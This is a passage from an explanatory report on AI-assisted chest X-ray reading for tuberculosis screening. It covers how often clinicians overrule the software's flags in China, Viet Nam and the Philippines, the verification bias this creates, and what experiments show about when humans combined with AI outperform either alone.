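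The lower figure applies if reviewers recognise only the 70 patients whom radiologists had marked the first time, and the upper figure if they accept the flag on all 229. Reviewers could reach the upper figure by approving every flag, but then the review would save no tests. To be useful, they would have to recognise many of the 159 patients whom the radiologists had not marked, and still dismiss most of the 13,286 flagged people without confirmed tuberculosis. A reviewer who knows that the software has flagged an image may well look at it more closely. Only records of how often reviewers overrule the software in practice can narrow the range.

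The study recommends this arrangement, which finds at least as many patients as radiologists working alone, with about a seventh of the reading. A clinic where radiologists already read every X-ray would therefore benefit. A clinic that already sends every flagged person for a test would do fewer tests but miss some patients.

### How far the Yichang figures can be trusted

The study probably understates how well the radiologists would do if their task were to confirm the software's results. They wrote their reports during busy routine work, on patients with all kinds of complaints, and a report counted as positive only if its conclusion named tuberculosis. If a radiologist saw a suspicious shadow in a patient with tuberculosis but called it an infection, the study counted that as a miss.

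Another Chinese dataset helps to show how much this matters. *The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same version of the software on 129,776 X-rays from three yearly rounds of screening among rural people aged 65 and over in Jiangshan. Here the radiologists were looking for tuberculosis. Two experienced readers judged each image, and a more senior one settled disagreements. They marked 1,579 X-rays and found 46 of the 101 patients with confirmed disease, a much higher share than in Yichang. The software flagged 16,129 X-rays and found 84 of the 101 patients.

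Across the three rounds, requiring the radiologists to agree with the software would have produced 1,431 referrals and found 45 patients. It would have avoided 14,698 referrals but missed 39 patients, or one for about every 377 referrals avoided. Letting the radiologists add referrals would have produced 148 more and found one more patient. The veto therefore misses fewer patients per referral avoided in Jiangshan than in Yichang, but only part of the difference reflects better reading. Confirmed tuberculosis was also less than a third as common in the Jiangshan X-rays, and any cut in referrals loses fewer patients where fewer people are ill.

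These readers recorded some other lung abnormality in 30 of the 55 patients they did not mark as suspected tuberculosis. As in Henan, instructing the readers to refer doubtful cases might have caught some of these patients.

Both studies also had only partial verification. They took confirmed cases from China's tuberculosis register, so flagged people whom nobody tested counted as false alarms. If some of these people had the disease, a veto would miss more patients than the figures indicate. In Jiangshan, the software flagged 45 people in 2020 who had no diagnosis that year but developed confirmed tuberculosis in the next two years. They made up most of the 74 patients registered in those years. The software may have detected early disease in some of them, or lung damage that put them at higher risk.

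According to the register, all 159 patients in Yichang whom the radiologists had not marked were diagnosed by some other route within six months. These "lost" cases were therefore delayed diagnoses, and the patients could become sicker and infect others in the meantime.

### When sputum tests are scarce

The argument for requiring confirmation is that tests are limited. MacPherson and colleagues note that in some places close to 60% of adults at primary clinics have symptoms that could be tuberculosis, and that offering Xpert to all of them could quickly exceed the capacity of the machines and the budget. Screening with the software reduces the number of people who need a test, but in Yichang it would still have taken 59 tests to find each patient, compared with nine if a radiologist had to agree.

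Suppose the Yichang clinics had only 638 tests for the 13,515 people flagged. Testing people first come, first served would find about 11 patients, while testing those whom the radiologists had also marked would find 70. When tests are that scarce, using a reader's judgement to choose who gets one is much better than not selecting at all.

If a human veto avoids 81 referrals for each case lost, the programme can still diagnose more patients overall by using the saved tests elsewhere. More than one in 81 of those tests would have to find a patient who would otherwise have gone undiagnosed. Many clinics could reach that rate. In the Delhi slums, for example, about one test in 19 was positive. But if the programme just buys fewer cartridges, it saves money and diagnoses fewer patients.

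The same reasoning favours raising the threshold first. Raising it from 0.35 to 0.75 increases the total number of patients found if more than one in 222 of the saved tests finds a patient elsewhere. Also requiring the radiologist's agreement increases the total further only if more than one in 33 does. Raising the threshold would also have missed few patients relative to the tests saved in a smaller programme in Nigeria, though the trade-off was less favourable. In *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*, a threshold of 0.50 instead of 0.30 would have cut sputum tests from 738 to 424 and patients found from 81 to 76, saving 63 tests per case lost.

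In some places, human readers send too many people for tests. *An Effective Health System Approach to End TB* describes screening campaigns in Viet Nam's Tien Giang province, where readers marked 27% of X-rays as suggesting tuberculosis in 2020 and 39% in 2021. In 2022 the programme let radiologists read only the images that the software had flagged. The share of X-rays marked fell to 17%, and the share of Xpert tests that were positive rose to 9%, from 4% in 2020 and 3% in 2021. Multiplying the shares gives roughly 11, 12 and 15 patients per 1,000 X-rays for the three years, so the drop in testing doesn't seem to have led to more missed patients. The campaigns had no comparison group and may have reached different people each year, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the software. Still, the result is consistent with the arithmetic, since requiring the software to agree removes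 many false alarms when readers raise a lot of them.

### What waiting for a reader costs

Waiting for a person to confirm the software's result also takes time, unless the reader is at the screening site. If the radiologist works in another town, the patient goes home before the reading is done, and someone has to persuade them to come back and give sputum.

The most direct evidence comes from the Philippines. *Benefits of Artificial Intelligence versus Human-Reader in Chest X-ray Screening for Tuberculosis* (Nampewo, Ariana and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of mobile X-ray van that worked in the same three regions in 2021 and 2022. In one, staff emailed the images to a radiologist, who took up to 24 hours to answer. In the other, Qure.ai's qXR gave a result within a minute, and staff were supposed to collect sputum from the people it flagged during the same visit.

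| | Radiologist by email | Software in the van |
|---|---|---|
| People X-rayed | 191,505 | 101,170 |
| X-ray positive | 21,707 (11.3%) | 11,381 (11.2%) |
| Had an Xpert test | 12,311 | 9,492 |
| Positive X-ray but no test | 43% | 17% |
| Positive on Xpert | 1,369 | 1,352 |

The software vans found almost as many laboratory-confirmed patients as the radiologist vans from about half as many X-rays, or 13 per 1,000 people compared with seven. If the radiologist vans had tested the same share of their positives as the software vans did, and the extra people had been ill at the same rate, they would have confirmed about 640 more patients, closing a little over half of the gap between the two rates. The rest must have other causes, such as differences in who came to the vans or in how well the X-rays identified patients.

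The comparison was not randomised. Other organisations ran the vans that relied on radiologists, and they may have been worse at following people up for reasons unrelated to the wait. One of the four authors worked for Qure.ai. Even when the result came in a minute, one in six flagged people went untested, so waiting is only part of the problem.

If the Philippine figures held elsewhere, though, the delay alone would cause more missed cases than many reading errors would. Of 100 people with tuberculosis flagged by the software, about 83 would get a test if sputum were collected on the spot, but only about 57 would if they had to wait for a remote radiologist, even one who recognised every case.

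The randomised trial in Malawi also suggests that same-day testing keeps people from dropping out. Of the 305 people flagged, 279 completed an Xpert test at the clinic and about 9% did not. Among those who started tuberculosis treatment, the median wait was one day in the group offered an X-ray with software, compared with 11 days under usual care. However, only 15 people in the software group and five under usual care started treatment. Because usual care included no routine X-ray, the trial shows that the whole same-day package was fast but does not isolate the effect of waiting for a radiologist.

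In the Philippines and Malawi, a radiologist also looked at X-rays that the software had read, but patients the software flagged could have a sputum test without waiting for the radiologist to agree. The Philippine vans needed a radiologist because the country's regulator had not approved the software to work alone. In Malawi, a consultant read the images remotely, and staff phoned people with abnormal findings and asked them to come back.

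## How often do clinicians overrule the software, and are they right?

In Viet Nam's district health facilities, physicians dismissed 58% of the X-rays that the software had flagged. Nobody knows how many of the people dismissed had tuberculosis, because the physicians sent none of them for a test. Physicians also sent people for testing whom the software had not flagged, and ten of the 720 with a valid result had tuberculosis. Dismissal rates elsewhere range from about 19% in mobile vans run by the same Vietnamese project to about 73% in Chinese township health centres.

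### The district facilities

The most detailed record of overrides is *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis*. It covers 24,945 X-rays from April to December 2022, at five district facilities initially and eight by the end. The non-profit FHI 360 ran the project with US government money, and its staff led the study. USAID's presentation on the project, *CAD-AI to improve TB case detection in Vietnam*, lists nine computers loaded with Qure.ai's qXR software, five for district facilities and four for mobile X-ray vans.

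The patients, all aged six or over, included people in hospital with lung disease, outpatients with coughs, diabetics, smokers and heavy drinkers, and some people with no symptoms or known risks. An on-site physician read each X-ray. Some physicians were radiologists, and others were general, diabetes or tuberculosis doctors. The software also read every X-ray and flagged those scoring 0.60 or more, a higher threshold than the maker's 0.50.

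The project called this parallel reading, but in WHO's version a flag from either reader sends the patient for a test. Here the physician made the final decision, so a flag from the software alone was not enough to send a patient for a test.

| | April–June | July–September | October–December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 5,826 | 9,696 | 9,423 | 24,945 |
| Flags | 749 | 1,363 | 1,538 | 3,650 |
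| Dismissals | 522 (70%) | 841 (62%) | 742 (48%) | 2,105 (58%) |
| Additions | 253 | 233 | 250 | 736 |
| Patients confirmed by Xpert | 50 | 148 | 199 | 397 |

The dismissal rate is easy to miss in the study's summary, which reports that agreement rose from 47% to 76%. That figure is the share of the physicians' marks that the software had also flagged, so it reflects how often physicians added marks the software had not made. The share of the software's flags that physicians agreed with rose from 30% to 52%. Agreement across all X-rays was close to 90% by the end, mainly because neither the physicians nor the software flagged most X-rays.

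The study credits training for the rise in agreement. Physicians who simply deferred to the software more often would have produced the same figures.

### Seven hundred tests for ten patients

Only the physicians' additions can be scored, because nearly everyone they added was tested. Of the 720 added people with a valid result, ten (1.4%) had tuberculosis, compared with 387 of 1,337 (28.9%) where the physician and the software agreed.

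The physicians' additions therefore used 35% of the programme's tests to find 2.5% of its patients. Each patient found this way took 72 tests, compared with between three and four where both the physician and the software had marked the X-ray. The additions had some value, because the software alone would have missed those ten people, but they were an inefficient way to find patients.

The study suggests that the physicians had misread these X-rays, or that staff had assessed symptoms and risks badly. Some of the 710 people who tested negative may also have been ill, because each person gave only one sputum sample and the laboratory did not try to grow the bacterium from it. But the people marked by both the physicians and the software were tested the same way, so weak testing can't easily explain a twentyfold difference.

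Clinicians can find many more tuberculosis patients among people the software clears when its results are less reliable. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, for people with advanced HIV. Clinicians there diagnosed tuberculosis in 58 of 170 people whom the software had not flagged, and laboratory tests confirmed 11 of those diagnoses. The clinicians decided without using the software's score, so these were not overrides. They also examined the patients and could order a urine test for tuberculosis, so the result is weak evidence of how well they read X-rays.

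### A dismissal removes the test that would judge it

When a physician adds a healthy person to those being tested, the mistake shows up in the record as a negative laboratory result. But a patient with tuberculosis whom the physician dismisses goes home untested, so the record looks the same as it would if the physician had been right.

This is partial verification again, but here the person whose judgement is being assessed also decides who gets the test. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks, traces work on this bias to Begg and Greenes in 1983 and notes that machine learning researchers later formalised a closely related problem as "selective labels".

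In the Vietnamese study, the software had flagged between 96% and 98.5% of confirmed patients among people with an Xpert result, depending on the quarter. The study's term for this is "pseudo-sensitivity", because the programme did not systematically test people whose X-rays scored below the threshold. The resulting distortion can be large. The same method would give the physicians a score of 100%, because physicians had marked every confirmed patient.

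More data of the same kind wouldn't help. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses how to compare human decisions with an algorithm's when the human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. If the decision-maker knows things that the records leave out, its method gives only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, it assumes that the chance of being tested depends only on recorded information, and that every kind of case has some chance of a test. Neither assumption held at the district facilities. Physicians considered the patient's condition as well as the X-ray when ordering tests, and patients they dismissed had no chance of a test.

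*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using experts' judgement in place of the missing outcome for cases that they reliably decide the same way. This is hard to justify in Viet Nam, where it would mean counting many of the dismissed patients as healthy. The physicians there were hardly consistent, dismissing 70% of flags in spring and 48% in autumn, and the method would assume their judgement is reliable when that is still in question.

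Another danger, according to the same paper, is that a model trained only on the tested cases learns how common the disease is among people whom a human already suspected, not among everyone. If a company used the district facilities' test results to improve its software, the new version would learn nothing from the patients whom the physicians had wrongly dismissed.

### How many patients did the dismissals miss?

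The rates in the tested groups give a rough range for how many of the 2,105 dismissed people had tuberculosis. The number is 29 if they had it as often as the people the physicians added, and 609 if they had it as often as the people marked by both the physicians and the software.

Neither figure is a strict limit, but the true figure is probably between them. The software had flagged everyone in the dismissed group, with scores of at least 0.60. Among people the physicians marked, those the software also flagged were about 20 times as likely to have tuberculosis as the rest. The dismissed group could have had a lower rate of tuberculosis than the people physicians added only if a physician's "no" outweighed the software's "yes" by more than the software's "no" outweighed a physician's "yes".

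The physicians' judgement was also informative, so the people they dismissed probably had tuberculosis less often than those whom both they and the software marked. The two Chinese datasets in which radiologists and software separately read the same X-rays support this. In the data from *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, 1.2% of people marked only by the software had confirmed disease, compared with 11.0% of those marked by both. In the data from Xin and colleagues, the figures were 0.3% and 3.1%. The table applies those ratios to Viet Nam. Its last column counts only patients whom the software or the physician marked.

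| If the dismissed people were ill as often as... | Share ill | Patients missed | Share of patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| the physicians' additions | 1.4% | 29 | 93% |
| the ratio in Jiangshan implies | 2.4% | 51 | 89% |
| the ratio in Yichang implies | 3.3% | 69 | 85% |
| people both had marked | 28.9% | 609 | 39% |

The two middle rows are probably too low, because the register behind the Chinese figures leaves out patients whom nobody tested. (The lower limit isn't safe either. In Jiangshan, people whom only the software had marked were less often ill than people whom only the radiologists had marked, though that comparison rests on a single patient among 148.)

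The changes over time in Viet Nam also point to a figure well above 29. As the physicians accepted more flags, the share of accepted people who tested positive rose from 23% to 30%. That share should have fallen if the physicians had been dismissing only people without tuberculosis. For every 1,000 flags, the programme confirmed 64 patients in the first quarter, 105 in the second and 127 in the third. If flagged people were equally likely to be ill throughout, the physicians missed at least 78 patients in the first two quarters alone. That assumption is shaky, because three more facilities joined during the year and may have served sicker people. The study makes the same argument in general terms and concludes that the physicians likely missed cases.

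Most of the dismissals were still correct in the narrow sense that the person did not have tuberculosis. Even at the highest rate in the table, 71% of the dismissed people would have tested negative. The study mentions one good reason for a physician to overrule a flag, which is that the software can mistake an object lying over the lungs for disease.

A screening programme expects to test several healthy people for every patient it finds, so dismissals aren't justified just because most of the dismissed people are healthy. It is better to compare how many patients the same number of tests would find among the people physicians dismissed and the people they added. The additions took 720 tests and found ten patients, or one per 72. If more than one in 72 of the dismissed people was ill, testing a random 720 of them instead would have found more patients. At the Yichang ratio, it would have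 found about 23.

A programme could narrow the range by testing a random tenth of the people its physicians dismiss. In Viet Nam that would have taken about 210 tests. About three would have been positive if the lowest estimate was right, and about 61 if the highest was. A sample this small couldn't reliably distinguish 1.4% from 3.3%, but it would show whether the physicians were missing dozens of patients or hundreds. Testing people the physicians dismiss is also a much better use of tests than sampling people the software has cleared, where finding one patient may take a thousand tests.

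### Did the physicians know what they were overruling?

Some of these 2,105 dismissals may not have been deliberate decisions to overrule the software. The physicians could see its result, but the study could not establish whether they looked at it, or whether they did so before or after making up their minds.

The way the facilities divided the work made this more likely. *An Effective Health System Approach to End TB* describes how one physician might order the X-ray in the diabetes clinic, a second read it in radiology, and a third order the sputum test in the tuberculosis unit. A flag could get lost between any two of them. According to the district study, software-first reading would probably have suited these physicians better, since they had less expertise than their colleagues in provincial hospitals, but the project chose parallel reading because the physicians made their decisions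 in separate rooms.

Some flagged people went without a valid test result for reasons other than dismissal. Physicians agreed with the software on 1,545 X-rays, but only 1,337 of those people had a valid result. The other 208 include people who were never tested and people with a "trace" result, a very weak positive that the study excluded. Altogether, 63% of flagged people had no valid result.

The physicians seem to have given the software's readings some weight. *An Effective Health System Approach to End TB* compares seven facilities before and after they received the software. The share of X-rays marked as suggesting tuberculosis rose from 10.7% in 2021 to about 20% in 2022, and diagnoses rose from 3,538 to 4,645 per 100,000 X-rays. In 2022, facilities in the same provinces without the software marked 8.9% of X-rays as suggesting tuberculosis and diagnosed 2,357 cases per 100,000.

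This comparison is weak evidence that the software caused the improvement. Staff received a handbook and training on the signs of tuberculosis at the same time, and the seven facilities already found more patients in 2021 than the others found in 2022. The two publications also give different counts for the programme. One reports that physicians marked about 20% of 19,289 X-rays between April and December 2022, and the other reports that they marked 9% of 24,945 over the same months.

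### The mobile vans

The same project ran community screening campaigns from vans, where a provincial radiologist read the X-rays on the spot. The radiologist knew each person's age and brief medical history, and staff could collect sputum straight away.

In 2020 the radiologists worked without the software, and researchers scored the X-rays afterwards. In 2021 three sites tried software-first reading and two tried parallel reading. In 2022 every van used software-first reading with a threshold of 0.40, so the radiologist was supposed to read only flagged X-rays.

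| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 51,441 | 17,078 | 28,112 |
| Marked by the radiologist | 14.4% | 22.2% | 14.5% |
| Xpert tests that were positive | 8.6% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| Patients confirmed per 100,000 X-rays | 1,205 | 1,136 | 1,174 |

In 2022, the software flagged 5,033 people and the radiologists marked 4,083. The published totals don't show how the radiologist and the software judged each X-ray. But the radiologists must have dismissed at least 950 flags, or 19%, even if every X-ray they marked was also flagged. If the vans followed the protocol, the actual dismissal rate was 19%. Any marks on unflagged X-rays would push it higher.

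Provincial radiologists reading X-rays from the vans overruled the software's flags a third as often as physicians in the district facilities did, even though the vans used a lower threshold, which made a flag weaker evidence of disease. Provincial radiologists have more experience than district physicians. They also decided what happened next, and under the protocol they knew that the software had flagged every X-ray they read. According to the district study, the order of reading may affect how often physicians agree with the software.

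The dismissals in the vans probably also missed fewer patients. Among the people the radiologists marked in 2022, about 8% of those tested had tuberculosis. If the 950 dismissed people had tuberculosis at the same rate, about 80 patients would have gone home undiagnosed, compared with the 330 the campaigns found.

Unlike the district facilities, the campaigns also offer a partial check on radiologists' negative readings. Between 2020 and 2022, physicians sent 1,200 people for a test because of their symptoms or risk factors, even though an experienced radiologist had read their X-rays as negative. Xpert found tuberculosis in 35 of them, or 2.9%, and 23 of the 35 had no symptoms. The 1,200 were probably more likely to be ill than others with negative readings, because physicians had selected them for testing. The published figures also don't include how many of them the software had flagged,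 so we can't calculate how often radiologists were wrong to dismiss a flag.

In the vans, software-first reading mainly corrected the opposite mistake, marking too many X-rays. In Tien Giang, for example, the share marked fell from 39% to 17%. Across all the campaigns, the number of patients found per X-ray barely changed between 2020 and 2022. That steady rate could hide a small loss of patients, because the 2022 campaigns all took place in the south, where tuberculosis is most common, while almost a quarter of the 2020 X-rays came from the north.

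### When someone rereads the dismissed X-rays

In Cao and colleagues' study of Chinese township health centres, radiologists first read each X-ray alone, then consulted the software's result and gave a final diagnosis. The study therefore avoids one of the main uncertainties in the Vietnamese record, which is whether the software's answer was considered at all. It was published in 2025 but uses data from 2020.

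The software flagged 268 X-rays for active tuberculosis, and the radiologists had not marked 226 of them. After seeing its result, they changed their minds on 30 of those 226 (13%). Assuming they kept their marks where they already agreed with it, they dismissed 196 of the 268 flags (73%).

The three specialists who settled disagreements counted an X-ray as active tuberculosis only if they all agreed. The published totals imply that they confirmed between 45 and 51 of the 226 flags. The radiologists accepted 30 flags, so they dismissed at least 15 people, and at most 51, whose X-rays all three specialists considered active tuberculosis. That is between 8% and 26% of the dismissals, based on the specialists' reading of X-rays rather than on sputum tests.

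The radiologists were more willing to change a positive reading than a negative one when the software's result differed from theirs. They had marked nine X-rays that the software had not flagged, and they withdrew five of those marks, but nine is too few to establish a pattern. Cao and colleagues think the radiologists lacked confidence in the software, which is understandable, since China had not yet approved any such product for clinical use.

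*Automated chest X-ray reading for tuberculosis in the Philippines* (Philipsen, Sanchez and colleagues, 2019) analysed screening in prisons and high-risk communities on the island of Palawan between 2012 and 2014. An independent reader reviewed 291 X-rays that the physician had read as normal but the software had scored as among the most abnormal, and judged 70% of them to be positive. Philipsen and colleagues estimate that acting on such disagreements would have increased the number of tuberculosis cases found by 22%.

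That estimate depends on a second person's reading of the X-rays, because the people screened had not had a sputum test. The 291 were also the most suspicious images, so the 70% can't be applied to every flag that a physician dismisses. It does suggest that some of the physician's negative readings were oversights that another human reader could recognise.

### Programmes that don't allow dismissals

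Some newer programmes avoid the problem by not letting anyone dismiss a flag. In the Manila project run by Médecins Sans Frontières, staff collected sputum from anyone who scored above the threshold or had symptoms. A radiologist could still add someone whom the software had not flagged. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project screened 14,739 people in about a year and found 633 with tuberculosis.

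The Delhi programme also offered a test to everyone the software flagged, and 91.7% completed it, according to The Pioneer. In Viet Nam's district facilities, 37% of flagged people had a valid test result. Delhi can therefore report how many of its flags were false alarms, while the Vietnamese facilities can report this only for the flags that a physician accepted.

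## Why do people who see the software's answer often do worse than the software alone?

When software reads X-rays better than a person, the person usually becomes more accurate after seeing its answer, but still less accurate than the software alone. They overrule it in many cases where it is right and follow it in some where it is wrong. A weaker reader can improve on the software only if the two make different mistakes and the reader can tell when their own judgement is better.

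Experiments can measure these mistakes, unlike the Vietnamese override records, because researchers use past patients whose diagnosis they already know.

### Thirteen physicians in South Africa

The experiment closest to tuberculosis screening is from South Africa. In *CheXaid*, Rajpurkar, O'Connell and colleagues (2020) asked 13 physicians to diagnose tuberculosis in patients with HIV. The physicians had six months to 25 years of experience with such patients. They saw each patient's X-ray and clinical details such as temperature, oxygen level and blood counts. For some patients they also saw an algorithm's prediction on a five-step scale, with a visual explanation. The algorithm used the X-ray and eight of the clinical details.

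| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 60% | 70% | 52% |
| Physicians shown the prediction | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Algorithm alone | 79% | 67% | 87% |

Showing physicians the algorithm's prediction closed only about a quarter of the accuracy gap between them and the algorithm. Accuracy here is the share of all patients classified correctly.

The physicians did catch more cases than the algorithm. About 41% of the patients had tuberculosis, so for every 100 patients, physicians who saw the prediction would find about 30 of the 41 cases and raise 23 false alarms, while the algorithm alone would find about 28 and raise eight. Fifteen more false alarms for two or three more cases found is a good ratio by the standards of screening, where a programme may run dozens of tests to find one patient. Accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts a missed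 patient and a false alarm as equally bad.

Lowering the algorithm's threshold would probably have been an even better tradeoff. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.83, so if its scores followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, it would have found about 85% of patients with as many false alarms as the physicians, who found 73%.

Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have mistrusted the algorithm or been too sure of themselves. The five-step scale may also have been unhelpful when the prediction was close to 50%. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations. The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they could not examine the patients and saw images below diagnostic quality.

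The algorithm outperformed the physicians mainly because it was better at combining the X-ray with blood results and other clinical details, which the physicians also had. When the researchers trained it without those details, its accuracy fell to 61%, about the same as the physicians' unaided accuracy. Most tuberculosis software scores only the image, so the gap may not be the same size in a screening clinic.

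### A hundred other experiments

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations.

Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

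The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One of the pooled studies found both outcomes using the same design and an AI that was equally accurate on both tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, though their data don't establish the cause.

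Neither explaining the AI's answer nor stating its confidence made a significant difference on average. This is discouraging for tuberculosis software, since marking the suspicious area on an X-ray is a kind of explanation.

The averages combine very different results from doctors, students and paid online workers, and much of the variation remains unexplained. The AI systems are also old. With better ones, adding a person would presumably lower performance on more tasks.

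The 2023 chest X-ray study *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* fits the pattern on overall accuracy. Three readers' AUC rose from 84.2% to 87.9% with AI assistance, while the AI alone reached 91.2%. But the readers' sensitivity rose from 74.5% to 85.1%, close to the AI's 88.4%, and their specificity stayed above the AI's. A clinic short of confirmatory tests might reasonably prefer the assisted readers to the AI at the threshold tested.

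### How radiologists weigh a prediction

The most detailed evidence on what goes wrong comes from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists read past chest X-rays from an American hospital and estimated the probability that a finding was present in each. Sometimes they also had an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart, rather than tuberculosis.

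The AI, an academic model from 2019, had a higher AUC (0.85) than 78% of the radiologists. Ideally combining its estimates with the radiologists' own would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

The radiologists took the AI's estimate into account. Seeing it reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. But it did not bring their estimates closer to the specialists' answer on average, whereas seeing the clinical history brought them 4% closer.

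A radiologist who sees the AI's result has to combine it with their own estimate. Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI then gives a result that is ten times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. If this result is entirely new evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds by ten, to 10 to 4, which is a 71% chance of disease.

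Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far real radiologists depart from this rule. In their model, the logarithm of the final odds is the sum of two terms:

- *b* × the logarithm of the factor supplied by the AI
- *d* × the logarithm of the radiologist's own odds

Someone who follows the rule gives the AI's answer and their own view a weight of 1 each (*b* = *d* = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own view. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would end at about 35% instead of 71%.

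Some estimates got worse because radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though they and the AI had looked at the same image. They also gave the AI too little weight, but that error can't explain the worse estimates, because a radiologist who adjusts an estimate in the right direction but not far enough still improves it.

Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 60% chance that the finding is present, while the AI estimates 30%. The AI's estimate should make the radiologist less confident, because the AI would normally give a higher estimate for an X-ray that looks this suspicious to a radiologist. A radiologist who overlooks this notices only that 30% is well above the usual 10%, takes it as support, and becomes more confident.

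In 22.5% of the assessments, the AI's estimate pointed one way taken alone and the other way once the radiologist's own reading was taken into account. Seeing the estimate in these cases moved radiologists about four percentage points further from the specialists' answer. In another 25.1%, even a radiologist who made this error would not overshoot, and seeing the estimate moved radiologists 9.5 points closer. In the remaining half, they could overshoot, and they ended about three points further away, so the gains and losses almost cancel out across all the assessments.

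The AI helped radiologists most when it put the probability of disease near zero and did harm when its estimate was in the middle range. If this finding carries over to tuberculosis programmes, scores near the threshold would be the riskiest to show a reader. Agarwal and colleagues also find that most cases are best left to either the AI alone or an unassisted radiologist.

These results use expert opinion as the standard, which may favour human readers, but they held when the researchers defined the right answer in other ways. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which people again gave too little weight to a more accurate AI, but gave it more weight if they believed it was accurate.

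### Too much weight and too little

Other radiologists have made obvious mistakes by following AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with suggested ratings, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

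This is consistent with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. A weight that is too low on average can still be too high in a particular case, especially if the AI's answer reflects something the reader has already taken into account, or if the reader is unsure and has little else to go on. The right weight changes from one X-ray to the next, so someone who applies roughly the same weight to every X-ray will sometimes rely on the software too little and sometimes too much. Telling staff to trust the software more would reduce the first error but increase the second.

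Readers may also accept the software's negative answers more easily than its positive ones. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on children's abdominal X-rays, looking for a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 81.7%. The radiologists' sensitivity was 49.7% without the AI and 47.6% with it, so it did not help them find more cases. But their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0%, well above the AI's 81.7%. They seem to have accepted the AI's answer when it corrected a false alarm, but not when it flagged a case they had missed.

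Similarly, radiologists in routine practice accepted negative results more readily than positive ones from AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026). Later scans were more likely to support the radiologists when they diagnosed a clot the AI had not reported than when they rejected one it had reported.

In tuberculosis screening this asymmetry would be harmful, because the software's main advantage over weak readers is that it catches patients they miss. The township radiologists in Henan showed the same asymmetry. When the software flagged something they had not marked, they changed their minds only 13% of the time.

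### What a gain requires

An imperfect person and an imperfect AI can in principle do better together than either does alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives conditions for this when someone combines their answers based on how confident each one is. The two must not make too many of the same mistakes, and their confidence must be a good guide to which of them is right when they disagree.

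This is demanding for a weaker reader. Suppose, for example, that the software classifies 900 of 1,000 X-rays correctly and the reader 750. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Only the software wrong | Only the reader wrong | Disagreements to settle correctly to beat the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 75 | 225 | more than 75% |
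| Correlation of 0.3 | 64 | 36 | 186 | more than 84% |
| The reader repeats all the software's mistakes | 100 | 0 | 150 | no gain possible |

In the first row, the software is right in 225 of the 300 disagreements, or 75%. To do better than the software alone, a reader who sees its answer must therefore settle more than 75% of the disagreements correctly. The more the reader's errors overlap with the software's, the fewer of the software's mistakes the reader can correct, and the higher this threshold becomes.

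If the reader settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair would get 825 X-rays right, however much their errors overlapped. That is better than the reader alone but worse than the software alone, as most of these experiments found. A reader who can't tell which disagreements the software has got wrong can produce this result without being stubborn or trusting the software blindly.

Suppose the reader instead overrules the software in only 60 of the 300 disagreements. If they choose those 60 at random, they will be right in about 15 and wrong in 45, and the total falls from 900 to 870. If they choose cases where they have good reason to be sure, and are right in 40, the total rises to 920. The reader's own readings are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the reader is better at choosing when to overrule the software.

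Experience doesn't seem to guarantee this knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues note that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI. They cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more.

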